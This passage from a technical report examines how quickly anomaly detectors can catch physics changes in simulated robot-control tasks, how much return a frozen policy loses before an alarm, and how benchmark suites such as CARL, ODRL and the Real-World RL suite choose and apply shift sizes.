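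These figures also assume that the detector uses the residual optimally. PEDM's score and most others like it use squared errors, which discard the sign. A shift of 0.1σ raises the average squared residual from σ² to only 1.01σ², while the squared residual has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ². The evidence per step falls by a factor of 200, from 0.005 nats to about 0.000025, and the average delay for γ = 10,000 grows to about 6,600 steps. Taking the smallest of 1,000 errors makes the shift even harder to detect when the state vector is short, because the score stays close to zero wherever the true next state falls among the candidates.

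Correlated errors also slow detection. A learned model tends to make similar mistakes in similar states, so consecutive residuals often err in the same direction and averaging them removes less of the error. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* analyzes the case where each noise value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh randomness. It shows that shifting such noise by δ is equivalent, in the long run, to shifting only the fresh randomness by (1 − ρ)δ. With ρ = 0.9 and a shift of one standard deviation of the residuals, each step gives 19 times less evidence than with independent noise, and the average delay at γ = 10,000 rises from about 15 steps to about 175.

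If the errors in different state values are independent, their evidence adds up, so an ideal detector would need about 70 steps to detect a 0.1σ shift in all 17 values of HalfCheetah's state, instead of 605 for a shift in one value. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Lorden showed that even when the size of the shift isn't known beforehand, a version of CUSUM that estimates it as it runs approaches the optimal delay for large γ. The main practical difficulty is obtaining a model whose nominal errors are small and unrelated from one step to the next.

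### The loss before the alarm

A large shift causes a large loss per step but triggers an alarm quickly, while a tiny shift causes little loss per step but may go undetected for the whole episode. Total loss is therefore greatest for a shift of intermediate size. The following calculation is illustrative, not a published result. It assumes that a fallback stops all further losses once the alarm triggers, that 1,000 steps remain when the shift begins, and that γ is 10,000.

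Suppose first that the lost reward per step is proportional to δ, which is plausible for a runner rewarded for forward speed whose motors have weakened. With the classical formula, the loss before the alarm is proportional to δ × 2σ² ln γ / δ², which grows as δ shrinks. It stops growing when the delay equals the steps remaining. Beyond that point a smaller shift only reduces the loss per step. The costliest shift is thus

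δ* = σ √(2 ln γ / N)

where N is the number of steps remaining. For N = 1,000 this gives 0.14σ. The more accurate delays put the peak at about 0.07σ and halve the loss there.

The table gives the loss under this rule and under one where the loss per step grows with δ². One unit is the loss per step at a shift of 1σ. The delay for 0.07σ comes from Siegmund's approximations, and the other delays come from Moustakides and colleagues, with a cap of 1,000 steps.

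| Shift | Steps before alarm or end | Loss if proportional to δ | Loss if proportional to δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.07σ | 978 | 68 | 4.8 |
| 0.1σ | 605 | 61 | 6.1 |
| 0.5σ | 49 | 24 | 12 |
| 1.0σ | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Under the linear rule, a shift of 0.07σ does more than four times as much total damage as a shift fourteen times its size. This is because evidence accumulates in proportion to δ² and loss in proportion to δ, so halving the shift halves the damage per step but, over most of this range, at least doubles the time over which damage accumulates. Longer episodes make the problem worse. According to the formula, if episodes had a hundred times as many steps, the most damaging shift would be ten times smaller and would do ten times as much total damage.

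The quadratic rule suits tasks that penalise squared deviations from a target, as the pendulum's reward does. Under this rule, the classical formula gives the same loss for every shift that the detector catches before the end, because δ² cancels. With the more accurate delays, the loss rises slowly with the shift, so no small shift is especially dangerous. The right rule depends on the task and the policy, and an experimenter can identify it only by measuring the return at several shift sizes.

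Both calculations treat the delay as fixed at its average. In practice some alarms come early and others never come, which flattens the peak. The calculations also ignore shifts large enough to break the robot at once, since no detector can raise an alarm before the first altered step.

### A slightly weak motor

The loss per step need not stay constant after onset. Consider a one-dimensional body whose deviation from its target is x:

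x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + 0.1 u(t) + noise

The noise has standard deviation σ. Without control, the deviation x grows by 5% per step, as a tilted pole falls faster the further it leans. The policy u = −0.55x counteracts this growth, so x is multiplied by 1.05 − 0.055 = 0.995 at each step. Without noise the deviation would shrink slowly, but the noise keeps it at a typical size of σ / √(1 − 0.995²), or about 10σ.

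Now the motor loses 10% of its strength, so its coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The multiplier rises to 1.05 − 0.0495 = 1.0005, which is just above 1, so deviations grow instead of shrinking. The typical deviation reaches about 45σ over the next 1,000 steps. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, the total over those steps is about nine times the total over 1,000 nominal steps.

The difference on any single step is slight. A detector that uses the nominal equation predicts 0.995x but observes 1.0005x plus noise, so the residual's mean is 0.0055x, which is only 0.055σ at the typical deviation of 10σ. The evidence per step grows with x², so the failure gradually becomes easier to detect, but the expected total evidence still takes about 840 steps to reach ln 10,000.

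As in the earlier table, that figure is too pessimistic. By Siegmund's approximations, the necessary threshold is near 3 nats instead of 9.2, so an ideal detector would raise its alarm after about 400 to 500 steps. By then the typical deviation has reached 25σ to 29σ. The exact average delay depends on x, which is random, and runs in which x stays small take longer. A detector based on squared errors, or one whose model added errors of its own, would be slower.

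A motor that loses 20% of its strength is much more dangerous than one that loses 10% if nothing stops it. The multiplier becomes 1.006, and the typical deviation would exceed 5,000σ after 1,000 steps. However, an ideal detector catches the 20% loss after around 150 steps, when the deviation is near 30σ. The alarm therefore prevents nearly all the damage, whereas with the 10% loss much of the damage has occurred before the alarm.

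Not every small shift builds up like this. Suppose a constant push of 0.1σ per step is added to the same noise. If the closed loop multiplies the deviation by 0.5 at each step, the push moves the resting point by 0.2σ, which is negligible. If the multiplier is 0.995, the push moves it by 20σ. The residual has the same distribution in both cases, so any detector based only on the residual takes equally long to detect the push. To learn which faults matter, a designer has to study how the policy and body together respond to a persistent error.

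### Bounding the lost return

The simulation lemma is the standard theorem that connects a change in dynamics to a change in return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two MDPs with the same states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest difference, over all states, between the two distributions of the next state under a fixed policy. They measure this difference by adding up the absolute differences in probability, so that ε lies between 0 and 2. If the rewards are the same in both MDPs, the discounted returns V and V̂ satisfy

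|V − V̂| ≤ βε / 2(1 − β)²

where β stands for the discount factor, since γ already denotes the time between false alarms. The quantity 1/(1 − β) is called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with its square.

The bound is often useless. With β = 0.99, no policy can collect a return above 100, but for a residual shift of 0.1σ in Gaussian noise, ε is 0.08 and the lemma limits the loss only to 395. Lobel and Parr attribute the excess to the usual proof, which adds an error of ε at every step. In this example, the total passes the maximum possible difference of 2 after about 25 steps, but the proof still adds ε at each later step.

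They instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the two processes still have in common. At least 1 − ε/2 of it survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. This leads to

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − β) − 1/(1 − β(1 − ε/2))

which gives 80 in the example. Lobel and Parr prove that nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, by building two MDPs that reach it exactly. In one, a state with reward 1 always leads back to itself. In the other, each step carries a probability of ε/2 of falling into a state with reward 0 and no way out. A hopper that topples and cannot get up is a fair physical example of this.

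Most bodies recover from most small errors, so the bound is far above the loss in typical cases. The bound also ignores how far apart two next states are, so states that differ by a micrometre count as completely different if the noise is smaller than that. The lemma is least informative in a noise-free simulator, where shifts are easiest to detect, because any change that alters the next state from even one state gives ε = 2 and a tight bound of 99 out of a possible 100.

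The bound is also loose because it takes the maximum error over all states, including those the policy never visits. The survey describes a second version that instead uses the model's error on data from a data-collecting policy, plus a term for how far the evaluated policy differs from that one. This extra term is zero for a frozen policy that supplied its own data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that further progress has to come from how one trains the model, since a sharper analysis cannot improve the general bound. Experimenters still have to run the policy in the altered simulator to estimate the loss from a particular physics change.

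### What a conformal guarantee covers

Some detectors have a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms without assuming Gaussian noise or any other distribution shape. They usually rely on conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores recorded earlier. For example, a detector might sort 1,000 nominal scores from lowest to highest and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the 950th. If the new step is also nominal and interchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance of an alarm is about 5%.

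A guarantee on the false alarm rate does not limit how many shifted steps the detector misses, because the calibration uses no shifted data. If the score is the size of a Gaussian residual, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate flags 5.1% of steps after the residual's mean shifts by 0.1σ, and 17% after it shifts by 1σ.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Mohit Prashant and colleagues, claims the opposite kind of guarantee, a minimum rate of true detections. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it given the current one. To set the alarm threshold, they run the policy in the training environment, sort all the networks' reconstruction errors, and take the error a fraction α of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new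 step are above this threshold. The paper puts the rate of true detections at 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the threshold lies above only 5% of the nominal errors, so a single network would flag 95% of the nominal steps. If a shift never makes errors smaller, the network would also flag at least 95% of the shifted steps, but only because it flags nearly everything. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms, as the paper intends, but it also reduces detections. For a shift too small to change the errors, the detection rate would equal the false alarm rate and could be as low as 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

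Their experiments show how much the scores actually separate the two conditions. For each of four tasks they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random changes to the actions and 500 with random physics parameters. The ranges for the parameters were very wide, for example 0.1 to 50 for gravity in the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, against a nominal 10. The AUROC for the physics changes alone was:

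| Task | Conformal detector | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.647 |

The conformal detector is clearly ahead of PEDM on two tasks and about level on the other two. This comparison is not evidence for or against the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The AUROC values do indicate how many false alarms would come with a high detection rate. If the scores were Gaussian with the same spread in both conditions, catching 95% of the shifted cases at an AUROC of 0.70 would mean false alarms on about 82% of the nominal ones. At Ant's AUROC of 0.86, the figure would be about 55%.

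Ant has the highest scores even though its range was the narrowest, with motor torque between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal value. This fits the equations, since Ant uses its motors on nearly every step. The other results combine very small and very large changes into one number, so they do not show which sizes of change went undetected.

Prashant and colleagues also report that reconstructing the state two steps ahead, instead of one, made detection more accurate but slower. The body's own motion can enlarge a small error between the two observations, just as it enlarged the effect of the weak motor. They suggest the longer interval for tasks where a single step changes the state too little to detect.

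## Benchmark suites that vary physics, and the return lost in them

Because the simulation lemma's bound is usually too loose to be informative about a particular body and policy, experimenters measure the lost return directly. They train a policy, change a parameter in the simulator, run the policy again and compare the returns. Repeating this over a range of values gives a sweep, a plot of return against the parameter. A sweep needs no detector, and most of the researchers who built suites for such experiments worked on policies that cope with altered physics, not on detecting the change.

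### Sweeps and contexts

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) ran an early set of sweeps, changing the torso mass and friction coefficient at test time. They treated differences between a simulator and the real world as extra forces on the body. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact point that opposes the motion. During training, a second policy, the adversary, pushed on chosen parts of the body, such as Hopper's foot or both of Walker2d's feet, and received the negative of the first policy's reward. They reported that policies trained against the adversary generalised significantly better to the test-time changes than policies trained with a standard algorithm.

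They trained 50 policies for each task from different random seeds. Many seeds are needed because, as Pinto and colleagues note, only a small fraction of training runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. Even policies with equal nominal returns may have different gaits, and the friction calculation above shows that the gait determines how close a foot is to slipping. Varying a parameter for a single policy is therefore weak evidence about that parameter's effect in general.

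Benjamins and colleagues (2022) define the contextual MDP so that the reward function or the starting states can also depend on the context c, but a physics change normally alters only the transition function.

An optimal policy in this setting must collect the highest possible return in every context, and a policy that receives only the state may be unable to do so. In an example from the same paper, an action leads to a state worth 10 points in one context and to one worth 1 point in another. A policy that receives the same state in both contexts must choose the same action in both, so it loses points in at least one. The paper proves that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if it also receives the context c as an input.

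A frozen policy without this input can lose return for two reasons. Its actions may no longer suit the body, or the altered task may be harder for any policy. To separate them, Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap

OG = E[ G(c, π*) − G(c, π) ]

where G is the return, π* is the best policy for context c, π is the policy under test and the average runs over contexts. The best return is usually unknown, so they approximate it by training a specialist on each context. Suppose a policy's return falls from 900 to 500 on an altered body, and a specialist trained on that body reaches 600. The gap is then 100 points, and the other 300 points of the loss would remain even after retraining. The estimate is only as good as the specialist, which may itself have trained badly.

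### What the suites allow an experimenter to change

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of the benchmark whose settings appear above. It covers the classic control tasks, tasks in the two-dimensional engine Box2D such as LunarLander, and walkers and robot arms in Brax, a physics engine from Google. The 2022 paper adds bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo tasks. Both versions also include Super Mario levels and an RNA design task, which are outside this report's focus on physics changes.

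CARL calls an adjustable setting a context feature. The table lists the ones that affect motion in cart-pole and in the Brax version of Ant.

| Body | Context feature | Default | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Push force | 10 | Whole numbers, 1 to 100 |
| Cart-pole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.1 or more |
| Cart-pole | Cart mass | 1.0 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Cart-pole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
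| Cart-pole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.05 to 5 |
| Cart-pole | Time between updates | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 |
| Ant | Actuator strength | 300 | 1 or more |
| Ant | Torso mass | 10 | 0.1 or more |
| Ant | Friction | 0.6 | Any |
| Ant | Gravity | −9.8 | −0.1 or lower |
| Ant | Joint stiffness | 5,000 | 1 or more |
| Ant | Joint angular damping | 35 | 0 or more |
| Ant | Angular damping | −0.05 | Any |

Some of these entries restrict what an experimenter can test. Cart-pole's push force takes whole numbers, so the smallest possible change is 10%, which the worked example above showed to be one of the most noticeable changes on that body. Lengthening the time between updates, which isn't a property of the body, makes each push last longer and gives the policy fewer chances to correct. Ant's friction has no lower bound, so the suite permits a negative coefficient, which has no physical meaning. Benjamins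 and colleagues leave it to the designer to choose physically sensible values.

The Brax walkers have no context feature for link length. For that, an experimenter can use the Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built on the DeepMind Control Suite. They wanted to reproduce difficulties that hold back reinforcement learning on real systems, among them delays, faulty sensors and physics that changes over time. Their adjustable physics parameters are:

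- for cart-pole, the pole's length and mass, and the damping of its hinge and of the cart's slider
- for the walker, thigh length, torso length, joint damping and contact friction
- for the quadruped, shin length, torso density, joint damping and contact friction
- for the humanoid, joint damping, contact friction and head size

Neither gravity nor motor strength is on the list.

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers four MuJoCo bodies (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). Each has a source domain, which is the ordinary environment, and 20 altered target domains, for 80 targets in all. Eight of the 20 set friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its source value, six change the size of a limb or the torso, and six restrict how far a joint can turn, to imitate a broken joint. *ODRL* also includes 24 tasks with a simulated robot hand. In some of these, the index finger and thumb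 have a half, a quarter or an eighth of their normal range.

Like a change in friction, a joint restriction has an effect only past a threshold. The next state is the same as on the nominal body until the policy tries to turn the joint past its new limit. A policy that uses only the middle of the joint's range would lose no return, and its motion would give a detector no evidence of the change.

Lyu and colleagues describe MuJoCo's three friction numbers as static, dynamic and rolling friction, but they are for sliding, twisting and rolling. The mislabelling doesn't matter here, because ODRL multiplies all three by the same factor.

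### Measured losses

The most detailed sweep in the CARL papers uses the pendulum. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the default task with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They then multiplied one context feature at a time by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and ran 10 test episodes at each value. The agent was brittle to changes in gravity, rod length, the time step and the limit on angular velocity, but changing the range of starting angles or velocities made little difference.

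The pendulum's equation helps explain why both very short and very long rods were hard. In the nominal pendulum, full torque can hold the rod still up to 24 degrees from upright. With a rod 2.2 times as long, this falls to about 10 degrees, and 2.2 times the gravity has the same effect. At 0.3 times the nominal length, each unit of torque changes the angular velocity 11 times as much as in training, so a torque meant as a gentle correction swings the rod violently.

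The speed limit behaved differently, with the task hard below 0.7 times the default limit and abruptly easier above that. To swing up from hanging, the rod must pass the bottom fast enough to reach the top with the motor's help, which by the equation takes a limit of at least 5.2 rad/s, or 0.65 times the default of 8. Below that, no policy can swing up a hanging rod, so most of the loss there would remain after retraining.

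The same team measured an optimality gap on cart-pole. They drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, trained one general agent on all of them without telling it the length, and trained a specialist on each. The specialists scored at least 30 points higher on the mean and the median, and the general agent finished about 40% fewer episodes. A similar test on the pendulum gave a smaller gap. Because the general agent trained on every length, the gap measures the return lost by not knowing the current length, not the return that a policy trained only at 0.5 would lose.

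Giving the agent the context does not reliably improve performance. On the DeepMind walker with varying viscosity, agents that received the context learned faster and reached a higher return, but on the pendulum with varying length, average performance barely changed.

The 2021 CARL paper tested LunarLander agents under the gravities of different planets. Benjamins and colleagues drew 100 training gravities from a normal distribution with mean 3.7 m/s² (Mars's gravity) and standard deviation 1.45. They trained agents with five random seeds and tested each on 100 episodes per planet. The Moon and Mars lie inside the central 95% of the training distribution, which runs from about 0.9 to 6.5, while Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter lie outside it.

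The agents performed best on the Moon and Mars but crashed least often on Pluto, where gravity is only about 0.6 m/s² and a lander has more time to correct itself. Fewer landings on Pluto earned a high reward, and the researchers suggest this is because the agents burned fuel as if gravity were stronger. On Earth and Neptune, some landings still succeeded, but crashes became more frequent. These returns are not comparable with ordinary LunarLander scores, because the researchers raised the crash penalty from 100 to 10,000 points for testing so that crashes would stand out.

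The Real-World RL suite includes a more direct test of a frozen policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents with the D4PG algorithm on four unaltered tasks, then changed each supported parameter in turn. They report that the changes reduced performance and often made the policy fail completely, and that the effect depended greatly on which parameter varied. They show the individual results only as plots.

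The returns in the suite's tables do not measure the effect of physics changes alone. On the walking task, for instance, D4PG's return falls from 983 in the ordinary environment to 514 in the easiest combined setting. That setting includes delays, noise and faulty sensors as well as a thigh up to 11% longer. The agent trained under all of these conditions, and the table does not show how much of the drop came from the thigh.

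ODRL answers a different question again, because its agents adapt. They learn from plentiful source data and a small amount of target data, limited to 5,000 recorded transitions when the target data for a walking body comes as a fixed dataset. The score is

NS = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

where J is the agent's return in the target domain and the other two are the returns of a random and an expert policy. If a random policy collects 20 and an expert 3,000, a return of 1,510 scores 50. The main finding of Lyu and colleagues is that no adaptation method has an advantage across all the kinds of shift. To measure harm with ODRL's tasks, an experimenter would have to skip the adaptation and run the nominal policy directly in each target domain.

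The number of test episodes also affects a sweep's results. If an altered body falls in one episode out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten test episodes contain no fall. The average return would then look normal even though the shift regularly makes the robot fall.

### When the physics changes

An experimenter using the Real-World RL suite describes a physics change in a perturbation specification. It names the parameter, its starting value, its minimum and maximum, a standard deviation for random changes, the scheduler that picks each new value, and the frequency of updates. The schedulers are:

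| Scheduler | How the value changes |
|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at the starting value |
| Random walk | Moves up or down by random Gaussian steps |
| Drift | Moves in one direction by random steps and stops at the limit |
| Cyclic | Moves in one direction and jumps back after reaching the limit |
| Uniform | Takes a fresh random value from the whole range at every update |
| Saw wave | Moves up to the maximum, then down to the minimum, and repeats |

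Drift and cyclic schedules can move a parameter up or down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues intend the cyclic schedule to imitate equipment that wears out until someone repairs it.

The update frequency is a whole number of episodes. At the fastest setting, 1, the suite updates the parameter once per episode, so the physics never changes within an episode. The published experiments also used updates every 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 episodes.

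In the easiest cart-pole setting, the pole length ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each upward step is the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, the average step is 0.016 and a cycle would take about 13 episodes. In the hardest setting, the range is 0.3 to 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so a cycle would take about 17 episodes. Agents trained under such schedules learned more slowly as the range widened, on all four bodies.

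The ranges need checking before use. The paper lists the humanoid's default joint damping as 0.1 but the easiest range as 0.6 to 0.8, which starts at six times the default. Only the hardest range, 0.1 to 1.2, includes the default.

CARL's experiments also change physics only between episodes. The 2021 CARL paper tests only static contexts and suggests contexts that change over time as future work, such as joints that stiffen gradually or a leg that breaks suddenly. In 2022, Benjamins and colleagues described context features as typically static during an episode, or at least changing much more slowly than the state. Lyu and colleagues also say that CARL's context can change from one episode to the next.

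### Turning a suite into a mid-episode test

Unless modified, these suites alter the physics from the first step of an episode. A test therefore cannot show how the anomaly score responds when the physics changes, and detection delay has to be measured from the start of the episode. OOD-RL-Bench has a change partway through the episode built in, but an experimenter who wants the parameters of an older suite has to add one by hand.

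The first addition is a step counter that sets the parameter to its new value at the onset. If the policy and simulator are deterministic once the random seed is set, a second run with the same seed and no change will match the first exactly up to that step, so any later difference comes from the shift. The experimenter should compare the reward collected after the onset, since the full return understates the harm. Suppose a runner earns 3 points per step on the nominal body and 1 on the altered one. If the shift begins halfway through a 1,000-step episode, the full return falls by a third, from 3,000 to 2,000, although the reward on each altered step falls by two thirds.

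The schedulers need rescaling to run within an episode. If they updated once per step, the easiest cart-pole cycle would take about 13 steps instead of 13 episodes, which is far too fast to represent wear.

The second requirement is to change the parameters while the simulator is running, leaving every position and velocity as it was. Many suites set parameters when they reset the environment, but a reset draws a new starting position, which invalidates the comparison. When the experimenter increases a body's mass this way, the added load is already moving at the body's speed. The test therefore omits the sudden slowdown that a real package dropped on a moving robot would cause.

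Keeping the state is harder when the shift changes a link's length. If a shin becomes 5 centimetres longer while the foot is on the floor, the same joint angles put the foot 5 centimetres into the floor, and the engine pushes it out violently. A detector would probably raise an alarm at this push, which no real fault would cause. An experimenter can make the change while the foot is in the air, or settle for making it at the start of a new episode. The suites avoid the problem because a reset can place the new body in a suitable pose.

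The third requirement is to update every quantity that the simulator derived from the old parameter. Gymnasium's cart-pole calculates the total mass of cart and pole once, when it creates the environment, and its equations of motion use the cart's mass only through this total. Changing the cart's mass mid-episode therefore has no effect unless the experimenter also updates the total. Without that update, a perfect detector would score 0.5 on the test.

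Updating only some of the stored physics values can produce a larger error than updating none. In the cart-pole step worked out above, making the pole 10% heavier should change the new angular velocity by +0.0008 rad/s. If the stored total mass keeps its old value, the change is −0.0021 rad/s, nearly three times as large and in the wrong direction. The code also stores the product of the pole's mass and half-length, which needs updating when either changes.

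MuJoCo stores a body's mass and its inertia (resistance to turning) separately. Doubling only a torso's mass makes it harder to push but no harder to turn, as though the added mass sat at a single point in its centre. If the torso is meant to be denser throughout, its inertia has to double too. The model also stores constants computed from the original masses, some of which affect how soft contacts are. The function mj_setConst recomputes these constants, and is safest to run on a spare copy of the simulation data so that the moving body's state doesn't change.

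By default, MuJoCo sets a contact's friction to the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients. If the foot and the floor both have a coefficient of 1.0, lowering only the foot's to 0.3 changes nothing, but raising either one increases the contact's friction.

To check for any of these mistakes, the experimenter can build a second environment with the new value from the start, copy the running body's state into it, and take one step with the same action in both. The next states should agree to within small numerical error. If they don't, the edited simulator still contains a quantity left over from the old value, and its results are for a body the experimenter did not intend.

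### Harm and detectability

A return curve directly shows how far a physics parameter can move before a policy's performance drops. Comparing the policy with specialists trained at the changed values shows how much of that drop retraining could recover. Neither result determines whether a detector would flag the shift, because detection depends on the next states, not the rewards.

The lander rarely crashed on Pluto, so counting only crashes would make the shift look harmless. But gravity there is about 3.1 m/s² weaker than on Mars, which makes a difference of 0.06 m/s in the lander's vertical velocity every fiftieth of a second in flight. A detector calibrated on Mars would therefore get new evidence on every step. The body with the slightly weak motor in the previous section is the opposite case, because much of the damage came before even an ideal detector could raise an alarm.

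A flat return curve in a parameter sweep is also ambiguous. Return may stay level because the parameter does not affect the motion, as when a foot still grips a slightly slicker floor. It may also stay level because the policy corrects every disturbance, in which case the next states still differ from the nominal model's predictions and a detector might catch the change easily.

A record of individual steps would show differences between runs that a return curve does not. If experimenters saved the states, actions and rewards from each run of a sweep, other researchers could later compute anomaly scores on the same runs that produced the return curve. This would be valid for detectors that only observe, because they don't affect the policy's actions. The runs would then show both how much return the policy lost under each shift and how soon each detector raised an alarm.

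## How the size of a shift is chosen

The size of a change to a physics parameter strongly affects both the return the agent loses and the detection score. Researchers have chosen very different sizes, with some raising gravity by at most 7% and others multiplying it by 20.

### Published rules and values

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro multiplied the parameters of cart-pole and the pendulum by fixed factors and kept the versions in which the trained agent failed. Danesh and Fern instead ran pilot tests to avoid changes that soon made the agent fall or crash. In ODRL, Lyu and colleagues set friction and gravity to the same four multiples on every walking body.

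*Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) both multiply a parameter by a power of 1.5 and reserve the most extreme values for testing. Both papers study offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which researchers train a policy on recordings from many variants of a task so that it can adapt to a new one. Nasvytis and colleagues chose the size of each shift by how much it reduced reward, but they applied this rule to noise, not physics parameters.

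| Source | What changes | Values, as multiples of the default | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Cart-pole: gravity, both masses, pole length, push force | 1/10, 1/9, … 1/2, then 2, 3, … 10 | Keep versions where the agent fails |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Pendulum: gravity, mass, length, speed limit, torque limit | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Keep versions where the agent fails |
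| Danesh and Fern | Gravity | 0.92 to 1.12 on cart-pole, 1.00 to 1.07 on walkers | Avoid early collapse |
| Lyu and colleagues | Friction, gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 | Same levels for every walking body |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gravity, joint damping, torso mass | Training 0.54 to 1.84; test 0.48 to 0.54 and 1.84 to 2.07 | Hold out the outer band |
| Jeong and colleagues | Body mass, friction | Training 0.66 to 1.52; test 0.44 to 0.53 and 1.95 to 2.25 | Hold out the outer band, with a gap |
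| Nasvytis and colleagues | Noise | Sizes that cost about 1%, 25% and 50% of reward | Match a target loss |

### Keeping only the failures

The cart-pole grid has 18 values for each of five parameters, which makes 90 altered versions, and the pendulum grid has 40. The smallest change in either grid is a halving or a doubling. The cart-pole factors are whole numbers and their reciprocals, so they get proportionally closer together further from the default. Five of the nine increases are to more than five times the default value.

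Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained an agent in the default environment, ran it in every altered version, and tested the detectors only on the versions where it failed. Every remaining shift is therefore harmful, so the results can't show whether a detector also flags changes that the policy handles well, or whether it would detect a shift that reduces the return by a tenth. The listed steps give no return threshold for failure, so another team might keep different versions.

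The surviving versions also depend on the agent. A more robust agent fails only under larger shifts, which are easier to detect, so a detector's score can rise because the agent improved. All three detectors in this study measure uncertainty in the agent's own network, so each one needs its own agent. The listed cart-pole results do not compare the detectors on the same gravity shift, because they use a value of 49 for MC Dropout (which randomly switches off units in the network), 78.4 for MC DropConnect (which switches off individual weights) and 98 for an ensemble of networks.

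The cart-pole equations may explain why that list includes no smaller gravity. When the pole is momentarily at rest at a lean of θ, a full push turns it back as long as g tan θ is less than a, which is 9.09 m/s². With default gravity, this is true up to 43 degrees, and the episode ends at 12. Gravity would have to reach about 43 m/s², or 4.4 times the default, before a full push could no longer reverse every lean up to 12 degrees. A competent policy could therefore keep the pole balanced at two, three or four times default gravity, and the selection rule would discard those versions.

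### Leaving out early collapse

Danesh and Fern reasoned that a fall or crash is trivial to detect, and they wanted to test whether a detector can raise an alarm before one happens. Their rule excludes the easiest cases, so the same detector should score lower on their benchmark than on one that contains only failures. It also excludes shifts so severe that no alarm could come in time, and an operator would want to know how common those are.

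The table gives their ranges with the average return over 1,000 trajectories. The defaults in brackets come from the code of Gym (Gymnasium's predecessor) and Bullet. The paper gives a nominal gravity of 9.8, although LunarLander's code uses 10.

| Body | Gravity range | Other parameters altered | Nominal return | Return, gravity altered | Return, others altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 10 to 11 | Link length 0.5 to 2 (1), mass 0.5 to 2 (1) | −78.7 | −107.2 | −113.7 |
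| Cart-pole | 9 to 11 | Pole length 0 to 2 (0.5), mass 0 to 1 (pole 0.1, cart 1.0) | 500 | 405.4 | 411.7 |
| LunarLander | 9 to 10 | Main engine 10 to 15 (13), side engine 0 to 1 (0.6) | 213.5 | 100.5 | 81.0 |
| Ant | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 1.5 (2.5) | 3,297 | 1,955 | 2,051 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.6 (0.9) | 2,821 | 2,037 | 1,947 |
| Hopper | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.65 (0.75) | 2,678 | 1,474 | 1,597 |
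| Walker2D | 9.8 to 10.5 | Power 0.35 (0.40) | 2,241 | 1,513 | 1,372 |

Most of these ranges contain the nominal value, so some trajectories labelled anomalous are almost nominal. If the benchmark draws cart-pole's gravity uniformly between 9 and 11, for example, 49% of the altered trajectories have gravity within 5% of the nominal value. In the cart-pole step worked out earlier, a 5% change in gravity alters the new angular velocity by about 0.0003 rad/s, a hundredth of the effect of a 10% stronger push.

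If a change is too small for a detector to see above its own model error, the detector can only guess, and its AUROC on that trajectory averages 0.5. Let p be the share of altered trajectories hidden in this way. Even if the detector separates all the others perfectly, its average AUROC cannot exceed

1 − p/2

For a detector that misses gravity changes below 5%, this ceiling is 0.755 on cart-pole and 0.65 on the four walkers. On the walkers, 70% of gravity values drawn uniformly between 9.8 and 10.5 are within 5% of the default. A mediocre score on these tasks may be due more to the range of gravity values than to the detector.

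The wider ranges have less of this problem. Only 5% of pole lengths between 0 and 2 are within 10% of the default. But very short poles cause a different problem, because the equation for the pole's rotation divides by its length. A pole of almost no length would spin very fast at the first push and probably end the episode at once, which is the kind of collapse Danesh and Fern set out to avoid.

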